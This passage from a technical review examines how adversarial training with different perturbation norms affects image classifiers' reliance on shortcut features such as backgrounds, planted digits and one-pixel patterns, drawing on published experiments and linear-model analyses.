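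The size of the copy changes the ℓ∞ result. If the copy is three times as large as the core feature, moving all the reliance to it lowers the ℓ∞ penalty to 0.33, because the adversary can change the copy by only a third as much relative to its size. If the copy is a third as large as the core feature, the adversary can change it by three times as much relative to its size, so an ℓ∞-trained model would not use it. An ℓ2-trained model would still benefit slightly from the small copy. If accuracy is unaffected, its penalty is lowest when a tenth of the reliance is on that copy.

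Adversarial training makes the regression model use features it would otherwise neglect, which is the general effect Shah and colleagues had hoped for, but in this model those features are the shortcuts.

The starting point also explains an apparent conflict with the two-feature example in the first section, where an ℓ1 ball made the model rely slightly less on the shortcut. The ℓ1 adversary penalises only the largest coefficient and so makes the coefficients more equal. This lowered the shortcut's coefficient in that example, where it was the larger of the two, but raises it in this regression setting, where it starts at zero.

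### Five features, solved numerically

Moayeri and colleagues minimise the loss for a model with two core features and three shortcuts. They build each shortcut from the two random sources behind the core features plus a source of its own, with a parameter η that controls the strength of the correlation. All features have the same variance, and the noise in Y has standard deviation 0.1. Their measure of reliance is the share of the squared coefficients that falls on the shortcuts:

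NFS(θ) = (sum of θ_i² over the shortcuts) / (sum of θ_i² over all features).

For ℓ1 and ℓ2 adversaries, this share rises with ε. Under ℓ1 it levels off at the fraction of features that are shortcuts, which would be 3/5 here, because penalizing the largest coefficient eventually makes all the coefficients equal. For an ℓ∞ adversary, the share stays at zero when the features are equal in size. When Moayeri and colleagues scale up the shortcuts, the ℓ∞-trained model begins to use them, and uses them more as the scale and ε rise.

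The measure probably understates reliance on scaled-up shortcuts because it is based on the coefficients alone, without the size of the features. In the near-copy example, when the copy is three times as large as the original, it contributes half of the prediction but only 10% of the sum of squared coefficients.

To test whether this reliance is harmful, they compare a model trained only on the core features with one trained on all the features. They then add random noise to the rule that generates the shortcuts, which breaks the learned correlation. Either model may have the lower loss on the original data, but as the noise grows, the loss rises more for the model trained on all the features. This holds for all three norms. For the ℓ∞ comparison, they set the scale of the shortcuts to 3 because the model wouldn't have used them at equal scale.

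Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the theorem. It treats core and shortcut features as separate coordinates, though they may overlap in an image, and its formula describes the average over the whole distribution instead of a finite training set. The setting also cannot represent a case where adversarial training reduces reliance on shortcuts, because the best model without an adversary doesn't rely on them at all. Networks trained on photographs do use backgrounds even without an adversary, so adversarial training could increase or decrease their reliance on them.

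### Tests on twenty networks

Moayeri and colleagues studied publicly available image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The main set contains twenty adversarially trained models, covering two architectures (ResNet18 and ResNet50), two norms, and five budgets per norm, from 0.25 to 5 for ℓ2 and from 0.5/255 to 8/255 for ℓ∞. Two models with ordinary training serve as baselines.

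The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets are not directly comparable, but they can be matched closely by accuracy on unmodified images. ResNet50's accuracy falls from 75.8% with ordinary training to 56.1% at the largest ℓ2 budget and 54.5% at the largest ℓ∞ budget. A drop this large complicates every comparison, because a weaker classifier will do worse on almost any test, whatever features it uses.

Moayeri and colleagues address this problem by comparing two kinds of altered data. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar corruptions to both the object and the background. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in people's homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints that break the usual link between object and setting. They divide each model's accuracy on the altered data by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio is roughly the same for all the models on ImageNet-C, but on ObjectNet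 it is lower for the adversarially trained ones. They conclude that adversarial training harms robustness specifically where shortcuts fail.

The background tests isolate shortcut features better than ObjectNet does. Moayeri and colleagues treat ObjectNet's changes as affecting only shortcut features, but turning a chair upside down also changes how its shape appears in the picture, so a model that relied only on the chair itself could still fail.

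**Foreground and core sensitivity.** Two datasets, RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, mark the part of each picture that matters for the label. Moayeri and colleagues add noise either to that part or to the rest of the picture and measure how much accuracy falls in each case. The sensitivity score is the difference between the two falls, normalised for how well the model tolerates noise in general. A low score means that noise in the background lowers accuracy relatively more.

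As the budget rises, the scores fall on both datasets with ℓ2 training, but only on RIVAL10 with ℓ∞ training. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ under ℓ∞ training because their shortcuts differ in size. RIVAL10 has ten classes with quite different backgrounds, so changing a background enough to suggest another class takes a large perturbation. In Salient ImageNet-1M, which has 1,000 classes, a small change may be enough. This explanation agrees with their theory of ℓ∞ training, but it is a conjecture because they did not measure the size of the background feature in either dataset.

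ImageNet-9 groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones and pastes each object onto a new background. The background comes from another picture of the same class in one version and from a random picture in the other. The background gap is the drop in accuracy from the first version to the second. The random version closely resembles the randomised-accuracy test.

Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained models had a larger gap than the ordinary models, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained models did. Training with the largest ℓ2 budget roughly doubled ResNet50's gap as a share of its accuracy on same-class backgrounds, from 9.7% to 18.9%.

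The Waterbirds dataset pastes landbirds and waterbirds onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures. Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer of each network on this dataset. All ten ℓ2-trained models, and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained models, showed a larger accuracy difference between matched and mismatched pictures than the corresponding ordinary model. This result concerns how a simple classifier uses features learned on ImageNet, not what happens when a whole network is adversarially trained on data with the bird shortcut.

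| Test | ℓ2-trained models | ℓ∞-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground sensitivity, RIVAL10 | Falls as the budget rises | Falls |
| Core sensitivity, Salient ImageNet-1M | Falls as the budget rises | No such fall |
| Larger background gap than ordinary training, ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Larger gap than ordinary training, Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The ℓ2 results are hard to dismiss because they are consistent across the tests and get stronger with the budget. The ℓ∞ counts are about what one would expect if training had no consistent effect. But Moayeri and colleagues report that the gaps on both background tests grow almost steadily with ε, so small ℓ∞ budgets may narrow the gap and large ones may widen it. Each combination of architecture, norm and budget has only one model, and all the models share the same two baselines, so the counts are weaker evidence than twenty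 independent comparisons.

Moayeri and colleagues repeated the tests on a wider ResNet50 with the same ten norms and budgets. At the largest ℓ2 budget, the network's background gap on ImageNet-9 was 50% larger than with ordinary training. Five other architectures, each with one ℓ2-trained model at a budget of 3, also followed the pattern. But in some of the wide networks, ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on the background. This may be partly because those networks were less accurate and so had less accuracy to lose. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can explain why an ℓ∞-trained model ignores a shortcut, but not why it relies on it less than an ordinary model does.

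### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study a setting in which such a reduction can occur. A model must tell two equally common classes apart using two noisy features, a core feature and a shortcut. Each feature is drawn from one of two Gaussian clouds, centred at +μ and −μ. The core feature always comes from the cloud that matches the label. The shortcut comes from the matching cloud in a share ζ of the examples and from the other cloud in the rest.

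Because the clouds overlap, a classifier that uses only the core feature makes some mistakes. Also using the shortcut avoids a few of them, so the best classifier on the training data already relies partly on the shortcut.

Besides ζ, the other important quantity is how far apart a feature's two clouds are relative to their spread. Wang and colleagues call this separability and define it as m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the feature is a single number with variance 1, m is μ². A larger m makes it easier to classify examples using that feature.

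Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change at every step. Wang and colleagues replace it with a simpler procedure:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the clean training data.
2. Move every training example by the full budget in the direction that most reduces this classifier's margin.
3. Fit a second linear classifier to the moved examples.
4. Compare the two classifiers on clean test data in which the shortcut matches the label only half the time.

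They derive an equation for the second classifier's relative weight on the shortcut and solve it for values of μ between 0.5 and 3, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. The ℓ2 budget is √d times as large, where d is the number of input dimensions, so that the total size of the perturbations is equal.

ℓ∞ perturbations improve accuracy on the balanced data over a broad range of separabilities when the shortcut is moderately correlated with the label. When the correlation is very strong, they improve it only if the core feature is more separable than the shortcut. If the shortcut is more separable and the correlation is strong, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues found no consistent improvement from ℓ2 perturbations in any setting, and they attribute the few isolated gains in their simulations to noise.

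A rough calculation suggests why. Averaged over the training data, the core feature points towards the label with strength μ_c and the shortcut with strength (2ζ − 1)μ_s. An ℓ∞ perturbation that moves both features against the label by ε reduces both strengths by ε, so the weaker feature loses a larger share of its strength. If the shortcut agrees with the label in 70% of examples, its average strength is only 0.4μ_s, which makes it the weaker feature unless μ_s is more than 2.5 times μ_c. At 95% agreement the factor is 0.9, and the comparison depends almost entirely on which feature is more separable. The calculation is approximate because the exact boundary also depends on how the clouds overlap.

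Equal budgets leave the difference between the two features' strengths unchanged, so under the rule from the previous section they do not change which feature a linear model learns faster. But they do change the ratio of the strengths, which affects how much the trained classifier relies on each feature.

An ℓ2 perturbation moves each feature in proportion to its coefficient, so a shortcut that the first classifier uses only a little moves only a little, and its share of the model's reliance does not shrink. When each feature is a single number with variance 1, differentiating the accuracy formula shows that a small ℓ2 perturbation always raises the shortcut's coefficient relative to the core feature's.

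Three cases show that the effects at this budget are small. The figures come from maximising the accuracy formula that Wang and colleagues use, and each feature is again a single number with variance 1.

| Core μ | Shortcut μ | Agreement of shortcut and label | Balanced accuracy, clean training | Change with ℓ∞ perturbations, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 83.1% | +0.03 points |
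| 2 | 1 | 95% | 96.4% | +0.01 points |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 63.0% | −0.5 points |

In these cases the loss is more than ten times either gain. ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on the shortcut most reliably where it was already doing little harm.

Wang and colleagues compared the two-stage procedure with standard adversarial training and found the same pattern, again using linear classifiers and two-dimensional synthetic data. They have no results for deep networks or photographs, and they note that separability is hard to measure in real data. Their model shows that the ℓ∞ exceptions among the wide networks are possible in principle, but testing whether it explains them would require measuring how separable the objects and backgrounds were.

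### Concentration on a few pixels

The ℓ∞ penalty also affects how many features a model uses. In a linear model, it tends to set many coefficients to zero, as the Lasso does. Splitting weight among similar features doesn't reduce the penalty, so a feature that is only slightly larger than the others can displace them.

In *Inequality phenomenon in l∞-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a similar concentration in deep networks. A few input features dominated the predictions of ℓ∞-trained networks, and the effect grew with the perturbation budget. The networks became easy to fool when Duan and colleagues covered those features or replaced them with noise.

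Chen, Dong and Xie (2023) measure the size of the effect in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*. They take each pixel's importance from the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel, then compute the Gini coefficient of these values, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every pixel is equally important and close to 1 if a single pixel has all the importance. They trained ResNet18 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a dataset of much smaller images.

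| Dataset | Gini, ordinary training | Gini, ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 0.544 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.530 | 0.666 |

On ImageNet-100, the ℓ∞-trained network had an error rate of around 70% with noise on the most important pixels, and it also did worse than the ordinary network with noise on randomly chosen pixels. On CIFAR-100, the ℓ∞-trained network coped better than the ordinary one with noise and with covered regions, despite its higher Gini coefficient. So concentration does not always make a network more fragile, and Chen and colleagues suspect that image resolution matters.

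A model can be robust to ℓ∞ attacks without relying so heavily on a few pixels. Chen and colleagues added a training loss term that aligns the network's input gradients with those of an ordinary network. At its strongest setting on ImageNet-100, this lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.933 to 0.694. Accuracy under attack fell only from 33.3% to 31.2%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. With the added term, the error under noise on the important pixels dropped to around 10%.

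A high Gini coefficient shows that a network uses few pixels, but not whether they belong to the object or the background. By the linear argument, an ℓ∞-trained model should rely most on whatever feature is largest relative to its budget, and that feature could be in either place. If the strongest features in Salient ImageNet-1M lie on the objects, concentration would help explain why ℓ∞-trained networks kept their core sensitivity on that dataset. Concentration on a strong background feature would instead lower core sensitivity.

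### Shortcuts across training examples

In *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, Li and Spratling (2025) use "robust shortcut" to mean a way for training to lower the total loss under attack by protecting some examples while making others more vulnerable. The term does not refer to a feature of the input, as "shortcut" does in this report.

The mechanism is again a penalty on gradients. For an ℓ∞ adversary, the loss under attack is approximately the ordinary loss plus ε times the sum of the absolute input gradients over all examples and pixels. Training can reduce this sum even if the gradients grow on a few difficult examples, as long as they shrink more elsewhere. Similarly, the linear penalty allows a larger coefficient on one feature in exchange for smaller coefficients on others.

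Li and Spratling tracked how much an attack raised the loss on each CIFAR-10 training image and found that the differences between images widened during training. In the most robust version of the network, an attack within the budget succeeded on about 20% of the training images, while about half withstood twice the budget. For about 14%, no perturbation in the direction of the attack changed the prediction, however large.

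This unevenness also seems to hurt performance on new images. Li and Spratling continued training the network with an extra penalty on the most vulnerable 10% of examples in each batch. A stronger penalty made vulnerability more even and raised robust accuracy on test images, though clean accuracy fell.

Examples in which a shortcut feature disagrees with the label seem likely to be sacrificed in this way, because they are few and are hard for a network that relies on the shortcut. Li and Spratling do not separate their examples by whether the shortcut agrees with the label, so this connection is a guess.

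## The view that a set shaped to the shortcut removes it

Tao and colleagues repeated the stacked-image experiment with a different perturbation set, and their networks learned to use the photograph. Their paper is mainly about "delusive" attacks, in which someone slightly alters correctly labelled training data so that a model trained on it performs badly on ordinary data. They treated the digit above each photograph as such an alteration, which adversarial training should be able to counter if the perturbation set covers it.

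### Two perturbation sets for the same images

An input x consists of a digit half x_m and a photograph half x_c. Each half has 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, which makes 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Shah and colleagues allowed the adversary to choose any x′ with

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 0.3.

Tao and colleagues instead required

‖x′_m − x_m‖∞ + ∞ · ‖x′_c − x_c‖∞ ≤ 1,

where ∞ · 0 counts as 0. The infinite weight freezes the photograph, but the adversary may change every value in the digit half by up to 1. Since the values only run from 0 to 1, it can replace the digit with any image at all.

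The uniform budget of 0.3 changes the digit much less. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) rounds every pixel of an MNIST image to black or white. An attack of up to 0.3 changes at most 6% of the rounded pixels, because only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the midpoint. An ordinary network given the rounded images was about as robust as the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. This helps explain why networks trained with the uniform set could rely on the digit and still withstand almost every attack.

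### Why the digit becomes useless

Suppose that a network has begun to classify by the digit, and that training reaches an image of a zero above an automobile.

1. The adversary looks for the digit half that most increases the loss. Ones accompany trucks in the training data, so it makes the zero look like a one.
2. The label is still "automobile", and the photograph still shows one.
3. The network trains on this altered image. The update weakens the link between ones and trucks and strengthens the link between the photograph and the label.
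4. The same thing happens to trucks, whose ones turn into zeros.

Learning the opposite rule, that ones mean automobiles, would not help the network, because the adversary would then leave the digits unchanged and the network would misclassify every image. As the network relies less on the digit, changing the digit does less damage, until it has no effect.

Under attack, ignoring the digit is the best strategy for any type of network. Given a network f that uses both halves, we can build a classifier g that runs f on the real photograph and an all-black digit half. The adversary can turn any digit half black, so f's worst-case loss on each example is at least as large as g's loss. The adversary can't affect g, which doesn't use the digit, so g does at least as well as f under attack.

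The argument needs only one digit image that the adversary can reach from every example. A budget of 0.5 is enough to reach a plain mid-grey image, so half the budget that Tao and colleagues chose would already remove any advantage from using the digit. The linear penalty gives the same threshold. A pixel that is white in one class and black in the other can add at most 0.5|θ_i| to the margin of both classes, while the attack subtracts ε_i|θ_i|. Using the pixel therefore still gains 0.2|θ_i| at a budget of 0.3, but nothing at 0.5.

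But the larger budget gives a stronger guarantee. At a budget of 0.5, the adversary cannot turn a clear 0 into a clear 1, so a network could keep using unaltered digits without increasing its worst-case loss. At 1, a network that classifies an example correctly under every attack must give the same answer whatever the digit half contains. Its accuracy with shuffled digits therefore cannot be lower than its robust accuracy.

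### What the networks learned

Tao and colleagues trained three image networks on 10,000 stacked images and tested them on 1,960. They used seven PGD steps, each a fifth of the budget by default. With a budget of 1, the steps add up to 1.4, enough to turn a black pixel white.

| Network | Ordinary training: test accuracy | Ordinary training: digits randomised | Uniform set: test accuracy | Uniform set: digits randomised | Shaped set: test accuracy | Shaped set: digits randomised |
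|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.9% | 49.1% | 100.0% | 51.6% | 91.3% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 49.2% | 89.7% | 88.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 100.0% | 48.8% | 100.0% | 49.2% | 91.5% | 90.8% |

Shuffling the digits reduces every network's accuracy to chance after ordinary training or training with the uniform set, but barely changes it after training with the shaped set. The results come from a single run, but a difference of about 40 points in all three networks is far too large to be sampling error.

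For the uniform set, Tao and colleagues found values near 50% when they randomised the digits, similar to those in the probably mislabelled column in the paper by Shah and colleagues. This suggests that the column shows accuracy with the digits shuffled.

Removal was nearly complete. A network that ignored the digit entirely would make the same predictions before and after the shuffle, provided the photographs stayed the same. VGG-16's accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, or about two test images. ResNet-50's fell by 1.1 points, or about twenty images, so it probably still used the digit a little.

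### Why ordinary accuracy fell

Ordinary test accuracy fell from about 100% to about 90% because the networks stopped relying on the digit, which is easy to read and always matches the label in this dataset. Telling an automobile from a truck in a tiny photograph is harder. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, GoogLeNet reached 95.4% on the photographs alone, which gives a rough idea of the accuracy possible without the digit.

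The networks trained with the shaped set score another four to six points below that figure. Part of the gap may come from the choice of network or the amount of data, since Shah and colleagues report a training set of 50,000 images. Learning from photographs may also be harder while an adversary keeps changing the other half of the input. Tao and colleagues do not report how their three networks perform with the photographs alone, which would have distinguished between these explanations.

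Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the digit will match the photograph when the model is in use. A network that uses only the digit is right about as often as the two match, while a network that uses only the photograph is right about 90% of the time regardless. The photograph network is better once the digit fails to match in more than about one image in ten.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

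Tao and colleagues base their choice of set on a theorem about training on shifted data. Let D be the original data, on which the model should do well, and D̂ the shifted data available for training. The ordinary risk R_nat is the average loss on unperturbed inputs, and the adversarial risk R_adv is the average worst-case loss when the adversary can move each input by up to ε. Theorem 1 states that for any classifier f,

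R_nat(f, D) ≤ R_adv(f, D̂),

provided that D̂ lies within a distance ε of D.

The distance between D and D̂ here is the ∞-Wasserstein distance. A matching pairs every example in D with an example in D̂ that has the same label, and is scored by the largest gap within any pair. The distance is the lowest score that any matching can achieve. One pair with a gap above the allowed limit is therefore enough to rule out a matching, however small the other gaps are.

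Tao and colleagues prove the theorem for whole distributions, but the idea is easier to follow for one pair of examples:

1. An original input x and its shifted partner x̂ are at most ε apart.
2. Distance is the same in both directions, so x lies inside the perturbation set around x̂.
3. The adversary attacking x̂ could therefore choose x, which means that the worst-case loss at x̂ is at least the loss at x.
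4. Averaging over all pairs gives the inequality.

For the stacked images, D̂ is the training data with matching digits, and D can be the same photographs with shuffled digits. Shuffling changes values in the digit half by up to 1 and leaves the photograph unchanged. The shaped set covers these changes, so a network's error with shuffled digits cannot exceed its adversarial error on the matching data. The uniform set with radius 0.3 does not cover them, so the theorem gives no such guarantee for that set.

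For the guarantee to be useful, the set has to cover the shift in the digit while leaving the photograph usable. A uniform set with radius 1 covers the shift but also lets the adversary replace the photograph. No classifier can then beat chance under attack, so the theorem's upper bound on the error on the shuffled data is at least 50%. Tao and colleagues note more generally that the bound may be loose when the budget is larger than the shift and can fail when the budget is smaller. No uniform radius works in this dataset, because a radius large enough to turn one digit into another also lets the adversary erase the photograph.

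The theorem also does not specify which classifier training will find. If the optimiser fails, as it did on the slab data at large budgets, the adversarial risk stays high, so the bound, though still valid, is not useful.

A set too small to cover the shift can still remove the shortcut. In the two-feature example, reversing the shortcut requires a change of 2, but a budget of 1 was enough to bring its coefficient to zero. The theorem's condition is sufficient for good performance on the original data, but training can succeed without meeting it.

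### Deleting or shuffling the digit instead

A budget that spans the whole pixel range lets the adversary replace the digit with anything, so one could object that the designer might as well blank out the digit half of each image or shuffle the digits among the training images.

Both alternatives would also leave the photograph as the only useful information. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate from their slab data, networks trained in the ordinary way learned the complex ones. Shuffling makes the digit independent of the label, so the best predictor on the shuffled data does not use the digit. Shuffling also trains the network on the same kind of data that the randomised-accuracy test uses.

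These methods also take less compute than adversarial training. With seven PGD steps, each adversarial update needs seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the network's weights, roughly eight times the compute of an ordinary update.

The three methods differ in how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. A network trained with the digit half blank was trained without digits and may respond to one unpredictably, unless the designer also blanks out that half at test time. A network trained on shuffled digits has learned to ignore zeros and ones, but perhaps not a five or random noise. Full-range adversarial training penalises responses to any content in that half that PGD can find. This could be an advantage, but Tao and colleagues tested only shuffled digits and trained no networks with deletion or shuffling for comparison.

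The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training can remove this shortcut, but not that it does so better than simply deleting the digit.

### What a partial budget adds

Adversarial training has a clearer advantage over deletion when a feature is partly useful. For example, the background of a photograph can help identify waterbirds because they spend time near water, even if a particular dataset exaggerates the link. Deleting the background would discard that real information along with the exaggeration.

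Tao and colleagues analyse a model that shows the difference. There are two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and −1. One strong feature has an average value of y, and each of d weak features has an average value of ηy, where η is small. All the features have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Someone then shifts the training data in one of two ways:

- **Exaggeration** raises the average of every weak feature from ηy to 3ηy.
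- **Reversal** changes it from ηy to −ηy, so that the weak features point to the wrong class.

Both shifts move each weak feature by 2η. Tao and colleagues let the adversary move every feature by up to 2η and derive the best linear classifier under attack.

After exaggeration, its coefficients are proportional to (1 − 2η, η, …, η). The attack subtracts 2η from the strength of each feature in the training data, which leaves the weak features at their true strength. After reversal, the coefficients are (1, 0, …, 0). The weak features now have strength η in the wrong direction, which is less than the budget, so relying on them cannot help under attack. A partial budget thus shrinks the coefficients of features stronger than the budget and removes weaker ones.

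The table gives accuracies on the original data, calculated from Tao and colleagues' formulas with σ = 1, η = 0.01 and 10,000 weak features.

| Method | After exaggeration | After reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the shifted data | 89.7% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial training with budget 2η | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Deleting the weak features | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Best classifier for the original data | 92.1% | 92.1% |

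After exaggeration, adversarial training recovers almost all the lost accuracy, while deletion does worse than ordinary training. After reversal, adversarial training and deletion give the same result. Adversarial training cannot restore the weak features' true direction, because the training data contains no evidence of the reversal.

The near-perfect recovery depends on a budget equal to the exaggeration, 2η. With a budget of η, the same calculation gives 91.0%. With a budget of 3η or more, the weak features drop out and the result is the same as deletion. A partial budget is therefore most useful when the designer has some idea of how much the training data overstate a feature, though they don't need to know the direction of the shift.

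Random noise works less well than adversarial perturbations of the same size because noise that is independent across many pixels largely averages out, whereas an adversary can push all the pixels in the same harmful direction. When Tao and colleagues planted small perturbations in photographs, training with random noise helped much less than adversarial training.

The digit experiment does not test partial budgets. Its designers used a budget of 1 because they wanted the networks to ignore the digit completely.

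### What the designers already knew

Tao and colleagues knew that the top half of every image held the shortcut, a digit, and that the bottom half held the feature they wanted, a photograph. They also knew that an adversary could change one half without changing the other. They built this knowledge into the perturbation set by giving the photograph an infinite weight and the digit a large budget, so they, not the training procedure, identified the digit as the shortcut.

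If the two budgets were swapped, so that the adversary could rewrite the photograph but not the digit, then by the same argument the best network would use only the digit. Both halves predict the label, so the data don't determine which one the network should use.

*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) extends the stacked-image dataset to ten classes, pairing each digit with one class of photograph, and adds a training penalty that encourages the network to keep its internal features recoverable from its output. The designer does not have to specify which half of the image contains the digit. But the penalty encourages the network to use the photograph as well as the digit, which is a different aim from removing the shortcut. A network that uses both may still change its answer when the digit is wrong, so using the photograph more would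 not by itself mean that the shortcut had been removed.

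## Does the outcome depend on whether the set reaches the shortcut?

The experiment with stacked images compares two perturbation sets on a single shortcut. Planting a shortcut in ordinary photographs allows a finer comparison, because the experimenter controls the shortcut's size and form and can place it inside or outside the perturbation set.

Most of these experiments come from research on "unlearnable" data, which uses delusive attacks to protect photographs people post online. The protector plants a shortcut and wants it to survive training, so experiments where the protection fails are successes for anyone who wants to remove shortcuts.

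### How to plant a shortcut

The design has three steps:

1. Add a small pattern to every training image. The pattern depends on the label, and the label stays correct.
2. Train a network on the altered images.
3. Measure its accuracy on clean test images, which contain no pattern.

In this test the shortcut is absent, whereas in the randomised-accuracy test it is present but uninformative. With ten classes, a network that learned only the pattern should score about 10%.

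A low score could also mean that the patterns had damaged the photographs. Wu, Chen and colleagues checked this in *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) by moving each pattern onto a different image and counting how often the network's prediction followed the pattern. They tested error-minimising noise, which is a faint pattern over the whole image optimised to minimise the training loss, and a pattern of their own that changes a single pixel. Predictions followed the noise 49% of the time and the pixel 72% of the time, while those of a network trained on clean images followed either pattern about 10% of the time. Networks trained on clean images also classified the patterned images with at least 94% accuracy, so the patterns had left the photographs usable.

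### Patterns within the budget

Tao and colleagues added six kinds of pattern to CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. They computed some patterns separately for each image, to push an ordinary network's prediction toward either the correct class or a particular wrong class. Other patterns were the same for every image in a class, and the simplest of these was random noise drawn once per class.

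Patterns that suggest a wrong class teach a network to misclassify features that occur naturally in clean pictures. Suppose every cat picture in the training set carries faint traces that an ordinary network associates with "dog". A new network trained on these pictures learns to associate the traces with "cat". Clean pictures of dogs naturally contain the same traces, so the new network classifies them as cats.

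The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on clean test images. During training, both the adversary and the random noise could change each pixel by up to 8/255, the same limit as for the patterns.

| Planted pattern | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Per image, suggests a wrong class | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
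| Per image, suggests the correct class | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
| Per class, suggests a wrong class | 9.4% | 10.5% | 86.4% |
| Per class, suggests the correct class | 13.6% | 14.4% | 83.2% |
| Per class, random | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |
| From a specially trained generator | 15.8% | 17.1% | 82.8% |

After adversarial training, every network scored within about 2.5 points of the 85.2% that the same training reaches on clean data. The patterns therefore had little effect, and adversarial training itself accounts for most of the drop from 94.6%. It neutralised both the random patterns, which took a few seconds to make, and the patterns from a generator that took about five days to train.

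Random noise helped much less, although it came from the same perturbation set. It raised accuracy by 17 points against the random patterns and by about two points or less against the others. It is not enough for the set to contain the right perturbations if they rarely appear during training.

Tao and colleagues also varied the training budget using ℓ2 balls. Their standard patterns for these tests had an ℓ2 length of up to 0.5. The best budget was about 0.4 for class-wide patterns computed from a network and about 0.25 for patterns computed per image. For random class-wide patterns, a budget of about 0.1 removed much of the damage. Budgets larger than necessary slightly lowered accuracy.

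All these budgets are smaller than the patterns' length, so Theorem 1 gives no guarantee, but the adversary can make a pattern useless without completely undoing it. Two random patterns of length 0.5 are nearly at right angles in an image with thousands of pixel values, so they are about 0.71 apart. A budget of 0.35 can move both to the midpoint, where they no longer distinguish the two classes.

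The figure of 0.1 is lower still, possibly because a network has to detect the faint pattern against a much stronger photograph, so even a small perturbation can disrupt detection. Random patterns may also be harder for some networks to learn. In DenseNet-121, these patterns did little damage even with ordinary training.

### A single pixel outside the ball

Wu and colleagues designed a shortcut that changes a single pixel by a large amount. For each class, they choose one pixel position and one colour, then set that pixel to that colour in every training image of the class. Each of the colour's three channels is either 0 or 1, so a 32 × 32 image offers 8,192 combinations of position and colour. They choose the combination with the largest average change across the class relative to the variance of that change.

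The shortcut can change a colour channel by up to 1, about 32 times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so an adversary with that budget can barely alter the marked pixel. Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with this shortcut and, for comparison, with error-minimising noise limited to 8/255 per pixel.

| Training | Clean data | One-pixel shortcut | Error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|---|
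| Ordinary | 94.0% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 82.7% | 11.1% | 83.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 87.7% | 43.3% | 71.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, ε = 1 | 82.6% | 50.3% | 81.8% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, ε = 2 | 73.5% | 73.7% | 74.5% |

Adversarial training with the ℓ∞ ball completely removes the effect of the noise, but the pixel still controls the model's predictions. Wu and colleagues emphasise a slightly lower figure, 10.61%, from a dataset with both the pixel and the noise, which they call CIFAR-10-S.

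Adversarial training can counter the pixel shortcut if the ℓ2 budget is large enough. With a budget of 2, the network trained on marked images does as well as the one trained on clean images. Changing all three channels of one pixel by the full range has an ℓ2 length of √3, or about 1.73, so a budget of 2 lets the adversary restore the original colour of any marked pixel. This meets the condition of Theorem 1. Budgets of 0.5 and 1 are too small to undo the larger changes, and they reduce the damage only partly.

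The shape of the perturbation set decides whether it reaches the one-pixel shortcut, and the total size of the perturbation doesn't explain the difference between the norms. An ℓ∞ adversary that changes all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 makes a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, almost exactly the length of the largest one-pixel change. But the ℓ∞ ball forces the adversary to spread this change over the image, while the ℓ2 ball lets it put the whole change on the marked pixel.

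The ℓ2 ball reaches the pixel, but it also lets the adversary damage the rest of the photograph, so accuracy on clean data falls to 73.5%. A set that allowed large changes to only one pixel at a time, much like the feature-deletion adversary of Globerson and Roweis, would reach the shortcut and leave most of the photograph unchanged. Wu and colleagues tested only ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls.

Ordinary data augmentation, which randomly alters training images, worked well against the pixel. Cutout blanks a random square of each image, which sometimes covers the pixel. RandAugment applies random operations such as rotations and colour changes, which can move or recolour it. Combining the two without adversarial training gave 79.7% accuracy, higher than any of the adversarially trained networks achieved.

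Adding an ℓ∞ adversary to these augmentations made the results worse.

| Augmentation | Clean data: ordinary | Clean data: ℓ∞ training | One-pixel shortcut: ordinary | One-pixel shortcut: ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 94.8% | 87.9% | 33.1% | 11.0% |
| Cutout | 94.8% | 84.6% | 61.7% | 24.6% |
| RandAugment | 94.9% | 85.5% | 71.2% | 44.9% |

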